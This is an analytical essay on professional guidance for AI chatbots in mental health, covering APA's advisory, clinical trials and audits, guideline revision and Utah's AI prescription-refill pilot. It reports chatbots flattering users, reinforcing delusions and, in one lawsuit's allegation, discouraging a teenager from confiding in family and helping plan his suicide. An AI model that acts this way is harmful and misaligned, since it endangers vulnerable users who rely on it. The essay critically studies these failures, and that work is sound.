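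APA took a stricter tone on AI chatbots in 2025 than it had on social media in 2023. The 2023 advice started from the premise that social media are "not inherently beneficial or harmful to young people", and its ten recommendations included encouraging teenagers to use them for social support. The 2025 advice began with a prohibition. The change is defensible because many people use ChatGPT as a therapist, while few treat Instagram as one.

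Throughout, APA tells developers what they "must" do, although it has no authority over them. It usually addresses psychologists, whom it can at least influence, in the softer language of guidelines. But it also says that clinicians "must screen" vulnerable patients for particular risks and "must also advise" patients that a bot calling itself a therapist lacks a health professional's credibility. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote either phrase as readily as one from a formal guideline.

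Some of the recommendations conflict. APA doubts that chatbots understand a user's history and context, which it considers essential, yet it asks developers to limit chatbots' memory so that users do not imagine a continuous relationship. A chatbot that forgets last week's conversation may foster less attachment, but it will also miss a decline that shows only over several weeks. The panel may have judged attachment the greater danger. If so, APA should have said so and explained why, because a developer can't act on both concerns at once.

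### Too cautious or too weak

The argument that APA was too cautious is about access to care. APA accepts chatbots as a possible supplement to "an ongoing therapeutic relationship", which does not help people without a therapist. APA acknowledges in the advisory that some young people have no other private outlet. A KFF poll in March 2026 found that 28 per cent of adults aged 18 to 29 had used chatbots for mental health support. Uninsured adults were especially likely to do so, and most did not follow up with a clinician, according to Sentio, an organisation that trains therapists.

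Psychologists' views are less categorical than the advisory's first recommendation. In APA's April 2026 survey, 54 per cent were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, though 93 per cent had concerns about certain patients using them. Forty per cent were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional is available.

The American Psychological Association (APA) moved some way towards this view in June 2026 with a guide for users. It suggests asking a chatbot for strategies from research-backed therapies, prompting it to challenge one's thinking, and not letting it displace sleep, work or time with other people. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) calls this the field's first attempt at "usable rules rather than blanket warnings". That is a little unfair to the earlier advisory, in which APA had already told users to withhold identifying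 details and to notice if they were hiding their use from others. In the new guide, APA still tells people to check what they learn with a health care practitioner, which assumes they have one.

Those who want more can reply that an advisory doesn't require any company to change anything. In *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots* (2026), the American Medical Association asked federal lawmakers to intervene. APA also wants legislation, so the disagreement is mainly about how much an advisory achieves in the meantime.

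APA recommends that every AI model intended for wellness or mental health support undergo independent testing before release, but it doesn't say what result should keep a product off the market. A company could do badly in an audit and still release the product while following the recommendation. ChatGPT, the product people use most, is not intended for mental health support, so on a literal reading the recommendation does not cover it.

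### Trials and audits

The best evidence that a generative chatbot can treat a mental health condition came out eight months before the advisory. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College built on the open 2023 models Falcon and Llama 2 and trained on dialogues written by experts. The trial randomised 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to four weeks of Therabot or a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. The effects on anxiety and eating concerns were also moderate to large.

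A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are getting nothing. The trial therefore does not show how Therabot compares with a therapist, or even a good self-help book. The researchers also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Staff monitored the conversations, which nobody does for people using ChatGPT. They stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written.

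*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of a general-purpose chatbot with 981 adults. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, assigned people to text or voice versions of GPT-4o and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

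Auditing chatbots with invented messages is quicker. In *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues wrote messages suggesting delusions, suicidal thoughts, mania and other symptoms. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 gave appropriate replies less than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for 16 human therapists.

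McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o mini), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, asking each chatbot every question 100 times. Clinicians had first rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. No chatbot directly answered the questions in the riskiest category, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk.

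In a 2026 analysis, researchers at Sentio simulated mental health crises with six popular chatbots and found that none met clinical standards for responding. The chatbots did reasonably well when the user stated the crisis outright and worse when they had to infer it. Sentio's summary doesn't list model versions, so a reader can't tell whether the result applies to any product now on sale. Sentio also offers courses on AI for therapists, so it has some interest in the conclusion that therapists need them.

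These audits mostly grade single replies or short exchanges. The worst reported harms developed over weeks of conversation, and a chatbot that passes a one-message test may still fail after two hundred messages.

### Delusions and suicides

OpenAI has published some of the data that only a company can collect about its users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, those shares were roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people, so even a small failure rate would affect many people. The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because many people in a group that large would be in crisis anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped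 some of them. On OpenAI's own tests of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version.

Clinical records provide evidence that does not depend on the company. In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have been harmful, most often by reinforcing delusions. That is about seven in 10,000, but the true figure could be much higher, because clinicians who never ask about chatbots have nothing to record. It could also be lower, because patients have always worked the technology around them into their delusions,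 so chatbots may not have caused the harm in some of these cases. Patients used whichever versions were available to them, so the count cannot be used to assess any particular model.

The public evidence on chatbots and suicide consists largely of lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death that April. They alleged that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next. An earlier suit concerned the death of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, and no court ruled on whether the chatbot had caused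 his death.

Chat logs are unusually good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but much poorer evidence of what would have happened without it.

### Which of APA's statements still stand

APA's central recommendation, not to use a chatbot in place of a therapist, still holds given this evidence. Heinz and colleagues did not test a chatbot as a replacement for a therapist, and humans supervised their product, unlike the chatbots available to the public. The statement that chatbots manage crises unpredictably also holds for every version in the audits, but developers have since replaced those versions, so it needs testing again on the newer ones. APA's claim that chatbots have encouraged self-harm and delusional thinking is credible as a statement that this can happen, and APA was right not to give a rate.

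The advisory warns about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. OpenAI's actions support this warning, since it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too sycophantic. But the advisory's language of amplification and "echo chambers" implies more certainty than there is about how much sycophancy worsens an existing illness.

Other statements were already weak when APA published them. APA wrote that secrecy about training data "precludes" systematic evaluation of the models. Secrecy makes bias harder to trace to its source, but the audits above evaluated models without access to their training data. APA also criticized chatbots because most process mainly text or speech and so miss facial expressions and posture. ChatGPT had accepted live video since December 2024, though it may not interpret faces well, and most people still type. APA cited Woebot as an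 example of an app grounded in evidence-based theory, but Woebot had closed to users in June 2025, five months before the advisory was published.

### Asking patients

The newest practical advice comes from researchers who recommend that mental health clinicians routinely ask patients about chatbot use. *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) describes their nationally representative survey, in which 19.2 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025, up from 13.1 per cent in an earlier survey. Of those who had, 63.3 per cent had not discussed it with anyone.

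APA's article *Discussing AI use in therapy*, which Sentio summarises, offers wording for asking patients about chatbots. At the intake interview, clinicians mention that many people use such tools and ask whether the patient has tried them. They then find out how the patient uses the chatbot, since rehearsing difficult conversations with it is different from consulting it before every decision. They also ask whether any replies made the patient feel worse, and invite the patient to bring examples to a session. Sentio's own research suggests that patients sometimes do not mention their chatbot use out of shame, but more often because it does not occur to them that a therapist would want to know.

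Family doctors, many of whose patients will never see a psychologist, have received similar advice. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) warn them that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy.

Im (2026), in *Ethical risk prevention in client generative artificial intelligence (genAI) use*, turns the advice into a procedure. The psychologist gathers resources, watches for signs of risk, appraises the risk, takes preliminary steps and then adjusts based on feedback. Im illustrates the stages with a worst-case example. The article is conceptual, and for now it is useful because it gets psychologists to prepare before a client mentions a chatbot in the middle of a crisis.

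The surveys show that many patients use chatbots without telling their clinicians, which is a good reason to ask, but they do not compare patients whose clinicians asked with those whose clinicians did not. The nearest comparison may be screening for alcohol use. Kaner and colleagues (2018) reviewed trials in primary care and emergency departments and found that, after a year, people who received brief advice following screening were drinking about 20 grams less alcohol a week (roughly two small drinks) than those who received little or no advice. These trials tested advice as well as asking, and the doctors knew what to advise because drinking less is nearly always safer, whereas nobody can yet say that using a chatbot less is safer for every patient.

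Asking patients about chatbot use takes a minute, so a professional body does not need a trial before recommending it. The suggested wording is still worth testing. A therapist who says that many people use ChatGPT for mental health support, and then asks whether the patient has tried it, may prompt one patient to disclose use they had kept private and give another the idea of trying it. A group of clinics could find out within months whether the wording has these effects by randomly assigning new patients to hear either that wording or a plainer question about where else they get support, then counting how many in each group disclose chatbot use and how many start using one.

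## Revising provisional rules

Developers have replaced most of the chatbots tested in the current studies, so professional bodies will have to revise their advice, probably more than once. A provisional norm is a rule or recommendation that a body adopts expecting to change it later, but it stays provisional only if somebody reviews it. APA's telepsychology guidelines are a well-documented case, because APA gave them an expiry date in 2013 and replaced them in 2024.

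### One revision from start to finish

APA invited comments on the old guidelines in summer 2022, about a year before they were due to lapse. Commenters strongly favoured a revision and wanted more on continuing education, storing confidential material, supervising trainees remotely and practising across state lines. In 2023 APA appointed a workgroup of seven psychologists, chaired by Sara Smucker Barnwell, who had served on the 2013 task force. The group had a draft by January 2024. After a 60-day comment period, APA's Council adopted the new text that August by 157 votes to 1, with three abstentions, according to Goecke-Watson (2024), who represents Minnesota on the Council.

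The revision took about two years from the first call for comments to the vote. At the same meeting, the Council adopted a statement on psychology's role in AI that a work group had written in the six months since February. The statement took less time partly because it describes what psychology could contribute rather than advising psychologists on how to treat people.

In 2013, the licensing boards and the insurer held six of the ten seats on the drafting group. For the revision, the boards' federation had a liaison and the insurer had no seat. Some Council members complained that the drafting had excluded applied psychologists, many of whom work outside health care. The complaint had some merit, since the drafters suggest that psychologists in courts and companies adapt the guidelines to their own work.

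### A year without guidelines

The 2013 guidelines were valid for ten years from 31 July 2013, so they expired a year before the Council adopted their replacement. APA can avoid such a gap by extending the existing guidelines. Early in 2023, the Council voted unanimously to extend its forensic psychology guidelines through December 2026, as Broder reported to APA's media psychology division.

Representatives' reports from the following meetings do not mention a similar vote on telepsychology. *Update from Division 53 Representatives to APA Council* (Cashel and Cavell, 2023) lists what the Council adopted on 1–3 August 2023, just after the expiry date, and telepsychology is not on the list. In February 2024 the Council approved an item called "Extension of Guidelines" without debate, according to the American Psychology-Law Society's *APA Council Meeting* (2024). The society reported that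 an item with the same name passed in August. Neither report names the guidelines concerned, so telepsychology could have been among them. But the guidelines most likely lapsed. The American Psychological Association states in the new text that the old one "expired in 2023", although the workgroup may have written that sentence before the February vote.

Few people seem to have noticed. The North Carolina Psychology Board's autumn 2023 newsletter, *Exploring the Benefits and Risks of Telepsychology* (2023), referred psychologists to APA's guidelines and dated them 2023, but APA published no edition that year. In May 2025, nine months after APA replaced the 2013 version, the American Psychology-Law Society's *Telepsychology Resources* (2025) still credited the guidelines to the joint task force that wrote that version.

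The gap could matter in court if, for example, a client sued over a video session held in October 2023 and the client's expert cited the 2013 guidelines. The defence could reply that APA had let them expire, and the judge or jury would have to decide how much weight to give them. In California this would matter less, because the state's binding telehealth rule still applied.

### What changed in substance

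The drafters expanded the eight guidelines to eleven, with separate guidelines for documentation, emergencies, supervision and emerging technologies. Confidentiality no longer has its own guideline. Perle (2025), a member of the workgroup, explained the changes in a webinar for the insurer that had helped write the first version.

The advice on meeting in person is where evidence most clearly changed the guidelines. The 2013 guidelines said psychologists "may consider" an initial meeting in person. The American Psychological Association now writes that a psychologist may prefer one, but that "there exists limited evidence that it is strictly needed". This is fair for the kinds of client that researchers have studied, but less reassuring for people in crisis or with severe and complex problems, whom the trials largely left out.

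The drafters also softened the 2013 clause on missing evidence. They kept the statement that a lack of evidence does not mean a service is ineffective, but dropped the remark that it may not be grounds for refusing the service. Instead, they compared untested remote services with untested in-office services and asked for a documented consent process that covers what is known.

The revised advice on technology vendors is more useful. Psychologists should have a signed agreement with any vendor that handles patient data, which the drafters call especially relevant for tools with AI features. They should reread vendors' data policies from time to time, because the terms may change. The emergency advice now includes a plan for dropped calls and guidance on clients who refuse to give their location. But the drafters still did not ask psychologists to confirm the client's location before every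 session, which the American Telemedicine Association had asked for in 2013.

The workgroup found it easier to add advice than to remove it. For instance, the dated advice to discuss who pays for "overage charges on data plans" is still there.

AI comes up mainly in the last and shortest guideline, under which psychologists should apply the same principles to any new technology, "present or forthcoming". This technology-neutral rule states a duty without naming a device, so it will not go out of date, but it also doesn't explain how to check a note that software has drafted. APA issued separate guidance on AI ten months later.

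The new guidelines expire after ten years, in August 2034, but the drafters recommend a review at seven, citing the "rapidly evolving nature of technology". They do not explain the ten-year term, which seems to be APA's usual choice rather than a limit. The Council gave its 2024 guidelines on older adults a similar term, but its 2023 guidelines on psychologists in national security expire at the end of 2028, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The seven-year review would also leave more time for revision. The last revision began in the ninth year, took two years and finished late, whereas one that begins in the seventh year would have three years before the guidelines expire.

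### How long the texts last

Four completed revisions of guidance on technology give a rough idea of the usual interval.

| Guidance | Old text | Replacement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telepsychology (APA) | July 2013 | August 2024 | 11 years |
| Telemedicine (FSMB) | April 2002 | April 2014 | 12 years |
| Telemedicine (FSMB) | April 2014 | April 2022 | 8 years |
| Technology in social work (NASW and partners) | 2005 | June 2017 | 12 years |

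The four completed intervals average about 10.8 years. Four cases are too few to establish a norm, and the average excludes texts that nobody has replaced, such as the 2017 social work standards. ASWB still offers those as the profession's technology standards and lists no successor, though they are more than nine years old and predate ChatGPT by five years.

Social work's accreditor instead revises its standards on a schedule. In 2024 and 2025, a task force advised it on the accreditation standards due in 2029, which will replace those of 2022. The *Task Force on Technology and Social Work Education Report* (Berridge, Bricout and colleagues, 2025) recommends making technology either a separate competency or part of the existing ones, and giving students practice with it in their field placements. A schedule ensures that someone reviews the standards again, but even if the accreditor accepts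 every recommendation, the new standards will arrive about four years after the advice.

### How guidance ages

In a 2001 *JAMA* paper, Paul Shekelle and colleagues measured how quickly clinical guidelines go out of date, using 17 that a US federal agency had published. They asked members of the original panels whether new findings had made the text outdated, and searched the literature themselves. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could not reach a conclusion about the last. They estimated that a tenth of guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8, and advised reassessing guidelines every three years. If telepsychology guidelines age at that rate, APA's are more likely than not to be outdated before their seven-year review.

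Laura Martínez García and colleagues applied a similar test to 113 individual recommendations from Spanish guidelines. They reported in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in 2014 that about one in five was out of date after three years. A guideline can therefore need revision while most of its recommendations are still sound, which is an argument for updating recommendations separately.

In a 2014 *JAMA* study, Mark Neuman and colleagues tracked 619 strong recommendations from 11 American cardiology guidelines into the next edition of each guideline. The later panels kept 80 per cent, downgraded or reversed 9 per cent and omitted 11 per cent. They kept about 90 per cent of the recommendations based on several randomised trials, compared with about 74 per cent of those based on opinion.

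A recommendation can remain through several revisions without being right, because a panel may keep old advice out of habit, as the telepsychology workgroup seems to have done with data plans. Recommendations based on opinion also go out of date at different rates. The duty to obtain consent has remained through every edition of these texts, whereas a statement about how chatbots handle crises needs retesting with each new model. Cardiologists mostly revise because researchers learn more about hearts, which stay much the same, but a committee on AI has to revise even without new findings because the product it described no longer exists.

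### Drafting time against the pace of AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides a rough measure of that change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which METR published in November 2026, found that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

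If the trend holds for *m* months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/3.6.

- A 60-day comment period covers a little over half a doubling, so tasks become about one and a half times as long while commenters are reading the draft.
- The six months that APA's work group took over its statement on AI cover 1.7 doublings, a factor of about three.
- A two-year drafting process covers nearly seven doublings, a factor of about 100.
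- The seven years before APA's recommended review give a factor of about ten million. Nobody should plan around that figure, since the trend may well change long before then.

These numbers do not measure clinical safety. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and a 50% success rate would be far too low for recognising suicide risk. Task length is also the wrong measure for much clinical work, because a good reply to someone in crisis may take a minute to write. A model that can handle software projects a hundred times longer than its predecessor could might be much better at noticing an indirect mention of suicide, no better, or worse, and only tests of that skill would show which.

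The comparison suggests that a committee should fill a slow document with lasting rules, such as who must read the note before signing it. Claims about what AI cannot do, or about how well a named product performs, may be false by the time the members vote.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date is easy to add to a provisional rule and is meant to make a body decide again, but the body can usually meet the deadline by changing the date. Washington DC's Board of Psychology issued pandemic guidance on remote practice that expired on 31 December 2020, before the pandemic had ended. The board's extension, *Guidance on Telepsychology and Remote Supervision During the COVID-19 Health Emergency* (2021), is dated 13 July 2021, more than six months later. The gap may have been even longer, because the board refers in the past tense to an event on 25 July.

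A psychologist who saw clients by video that March could not have known whether the old guidance still applied. DC Health's *Tele-Psychology And Remote Supervision* lists further extensions in 2022 and 2023, then a final version marked "EXTENDED PERMANENTLY". The guidance may be worth keeping permanently, but the emergency it was written for had ended by then.

The Canadian Psychological Association marked its 2020 ethical guidelines for remote services as provisional by putting "Interim" in the title, and replaced them in 2023, according to its *CPA Releases Telepsychology Guidelines* (2023). It moved much faster than the American Psychological Association, though its guidelines were much shorter and the profession had just moved online.

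### Event triggers

A body can tie a rule's expiry to an event instead of a date, but somebody must then watch for the event and have a replacement ready. The American suspension of the in-person examination requirement for prescribing controlled drugs originally depended on the COVID-19 public health emergency, which ended in May 2023, before the Drug Enforcement Administration had settled on permanent rules. Its proposals, which would have brought back in-person visits for some prescriptions, had drawn about 38,000 comments.

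The government resorted to temporary extensions. After a short extension in May, *DEA, HHS Extend Telemedicine Flexibilities Through 2024* (Psychiatric News, 2023), published about five weeks before the first deadline, reported a second. Psychiatric News (2025) reported that a third followed because the agencies needed more time to write long-term rules without disrupting care. A fourth came later. Each extension protected patients from suddenly losing treatment but left them and their clinics unsure whether their prescriptions could continue after the next deadline.

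A committee can review its provisional rule on AI scribes when an audit is published or a report of a serious error is confirmed. A change in the underlying model would be a more obvious trigger and an earlier one, but the vendor may not announce it, and the committee would then not know to start a review.

### A stable core with a dated annex

The counsellors' plan to move AI out of their ethics code is one version of this method. APA did something similar on a smaller scale in 2025, when it published a compendium of applications and resources separately from its telepsychology guidelines. The lasting duties can then stay in one document while staff update the practical detail in another. However, staff must keep the two consistent, and a licensing board may adopt the core without the annex.

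An annex written by another organisation can also change while the core stays the same. For advice on wiping old computers, the American Psychological Association cites a 2014 edition of guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The agency replaced that edition in September 2025, thirteen months after the Council's vote. Citing "the current edition" would have avoided the problem in an advisory text. That wording is harder to use in a binding rule, because a board that adopts another organisation's future editions gives that organisation the power to change the law.

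### Living guidelines

In a living guideline, the panel updates recommendations one by one as evidence arrives. The World Health Organization began one on drugs for COVID-19 in September 2020 and had published 14 versions by November 2023. In September 2021 its panel suggested an antibody combination, casirivimab and imdevimab, for certain patients. A year later it strongly advised against the combination, because laboratory tests indicated that it no longer worked on the variants then circulating. A committee that recommends a chatbot faces a similar problem whenever the developer replaces the model, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

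Living guidelines are expensive because staff must keep searching the literature and panels must keep meeting. A national taskforce in Australia at first updated its COVID-19 guidelines every week, but it stopped maintaining them as living guidelines when its funding ended in June 2023. There might also be too little new research on AI in psychotherapy to justify frequent meetings, although repeated audits of products could supply some.

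Members may stop reading frequent revisions before the body runs out of money to produce them. The closest evidence comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about possible drug problems. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. Many of the overridden alerts were unimportant, and people who receive many trivial notices learn to dismiss the serious ones. A psychologist with a full caseload is unlikely to read a new version every three months. A body could write to members only when a duty changes, and publish smaller corrections for those who look them up.

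Frequent revisions also make it harder for a court to establish which version applied on the day of a session. If a new edition appears once a decade, a lawyer can usually tell which one applied, but if four appear a year, the lawyer needs an archive with the exact date of each. Psychologists need a reasonable time to learn of each change, so a version published the day before a session is poor evidence of what a competent psychologist knew at the time.

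### Planned adaptive regulation

Under planned adaptive regulation, a regulator adopts a rule, schedules its review and pays for research on the questions the review must answer. An ordinary expiry date does not provide for such research. In a 2010 survey of American health, safety and environmental regulation, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen found few programmes that used planned adaptive regulation.

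The regulation of air pollution is one example. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards at least every five years. When the agency first limited fine particles in 1997, industry disputed the studies behind the limit. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and vehicle makers fund jointly, had independent scientists reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the findings. Industry helped pay for this research but did not control the result. The agency tightened its limits in 2006, 2012 and 2024.

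The research cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which no professional association could afford. The legal deadline did not ensure timely reviews either. The first review of the 1997 limits took nine years, and the agency left its standard for airborne lead unchanged from 1978 to 2008.

A professional body can apply the principle at much lower cost. For AI scribes, it could put the duties to obtain consent and check every draft in a core text with no expiry date. An annex could list each product's error rate on scripted sessions, with the version tested, and lapse after six months unless someone repeats the test. If the body budgets for the repeat when it publishes the annex, the review will have new results to consider. The body should also keep every past version online with the dates on which it applied, so that a psychologist who has to defend a three-year-old note can find the advice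 that was current when they signed it.

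## When AI can do the professional's work

When a psychologist uses a video platform or an AI scribe, the psychologist is still answerable for the care. Some AI systems now provide the care themselves, by deciding whether a patient may have more blood pressure tablets or by holding the conversation that a client would otherwise have had with a therapist. Clients still need to give consent and keep their privacy, but somebody has to decide who owes them those duties. The first rule this calls into question is one in almost every text on AI, that a human reviews the output and stays responsible for it. A board can make a licensee responsible by writing a rule, but that doesn't show that the licensee's review protects anyone, which researchers have begun to test.

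### Whether reviewers catch errors

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to answer 18 simulated patient messages, starting from AI-written drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of these, and only one physician addressed all four. The physicians may have read less carefully than usual because no real patient depended on the replies, but they also had no patients waiting, which should have helped them.

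Training may not be enough to stop professionals from accepting wrong advice from AI. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to judge its output. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group got sound advice throughout, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on average and the second 73.3 per cent. Any model a clinic would now buy would be wrong much less often, but people tend to check less when errors are rare, so its errors could still go unnoticed.

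A reviewer also has to improve on what the software would have done alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. Two trials by Ethan Goh and colleagues fit this pattern. In the first, on diagnosis, physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as physicians without it and well below GPT-4 alone. In the second, published in 2025 and on treatment decisions, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 percentage points, but they still did no better than GPT-4 alone.

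An example with invented numbers shows why this can happen. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of an AI system's errors and overrules 3 per cent of its correct answers. If the system is right in 80 cases out of 100, review raises the number of correct answers to about 86. If the system is right in 95, the same reviewer lowers the number to about 94. GPT-4 is an old model, and as models improve, more tasks move towards the second case.

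Defenders of review can fairly object that this arithmetic treats all errors alike. A reviewer who stops one fatal prescription while delaying three harmless ones has helped patients, even though the total score fell. But then the reviewer's job is to look for dangerous errors, and a rule to "review the output" doesn't specify that.

Giving the human and the software different jobs has worked better. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, led by Kristina Lång, software sorted mammograms by risk. Two radiologists read the highest-risk scans, as is usual, and only one read the rest. Radiologists using the software found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and results published in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that surfaced between screenings. In Nairobi in 2025, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health had software check clinicians as they worked, instead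 of having clinicians check the software, as is usual. Over nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the software made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than those without it.

A drafting committee could use these results to make the duty more specific. It could ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the software's, and ask clinics to occasionally add known errors to the queue to measure how many get through. Neither step works for a therapy chatbot, because reviewers can check replies only after the client has read them, when a harmful one has already had its effect.

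### Skills after a period with AI

Review also depends on people who could do the task themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. They compared only procedures done without the software, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

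The 95 per cent confidence interval for that fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Nobody randomised the doctors or the patients, so a change in season or in the kind of patient could explain some of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software, and the trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors' rate was 28.3 per cent before and 27.2 per cent after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but their rate afterwards was not significantly different from their rate before.

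The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish one. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software's removal were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure, for adenomas, was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The intervals overlap, so a modest loss is compatible with both. The software had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, which may have given them little reason to rely on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase.

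A psychologist who let software flag suicide risk for two years would have no number comparable to the count that colonoscopy produces, and might notice a decline in their own skill only after missing a patient at risk. Requiring some unassisted work each month would be an easy precaution, and clinics could use the same cases to check the software.

### When not using AI becomes the lapse

Under current guidance, professionals have to justify using AI, but the standard of care could change so that they have to justify not using it. A trial of an AI tool would first have to show that it prevents a serious harm, and the tool would have to be cheap and widely available. An expert witness could then testify that a competent practitioner would have used it, and a practitioner who hadn't would have to explain why.

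Courts have occasionally required a precaution before it was common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather reports, although few tug owners supplied one. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a simple, harmless test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test patients under 40. Neither decision is typical, since following medical custom usually protects a doctor, but they show that practitioners cannot rely on common practice as a defense.

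Lawyers have come closest to stating the reversal for AI. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association wrote that lawyers may eventually have to use generative AI to complete certain tasks competently, but it did not name the tasks or a date. An Ontario judge had gone further in 2018, in *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.*, by reducing the legal costs that the losing party had to pay and remarking that AI would have cut the winning lawyers' preparation time. The ruling did not concern negligence, but it did make failing to use AI cost money.

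In medicine, breast screening is a plausible early area for claims over failing to use AI, because of the Swedish trial. Such claims are much further off in psychotherapy, which has no comparable trial. The first claims in mental health will more likely concern something narrow, such as a prescriber who ignored an available check for drug interactions.

After a reversal, practitioners could be blamed either for rejecting AI's advice or for not seeking it. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 50 per cent when AI had also missed the bleed and 73 per cent when AI had caught it. The radiologist's work was identical each time. The FSMB already wants physicians to document why they departed from an AI recommendation, and these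 results suggest that doing so is prudent. But if AI became the standard, failing to consult it would be harder to defend than departing from its recommendation.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone furthest in letting software do a professional's task. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has processed prescription renewal requests there. The state made exceptions to its rules on licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. The system covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

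In Doctronic's Utah pilot, a patient renewing a prescription confirms their identity online and answers a chatbot's questions about the drug and their medical history. The software then looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it recommends the renewal. Otherwise it passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor. In the first phase, a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacist, and physicians check a tenth of them later, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

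The state published results from the first five months in May. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewal in 72 and passed 28 to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. Physicians thought 31 per cent of the cases passed to them had not needed referral. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a briefing for the medical board, summarises the data as showing that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as with one another.

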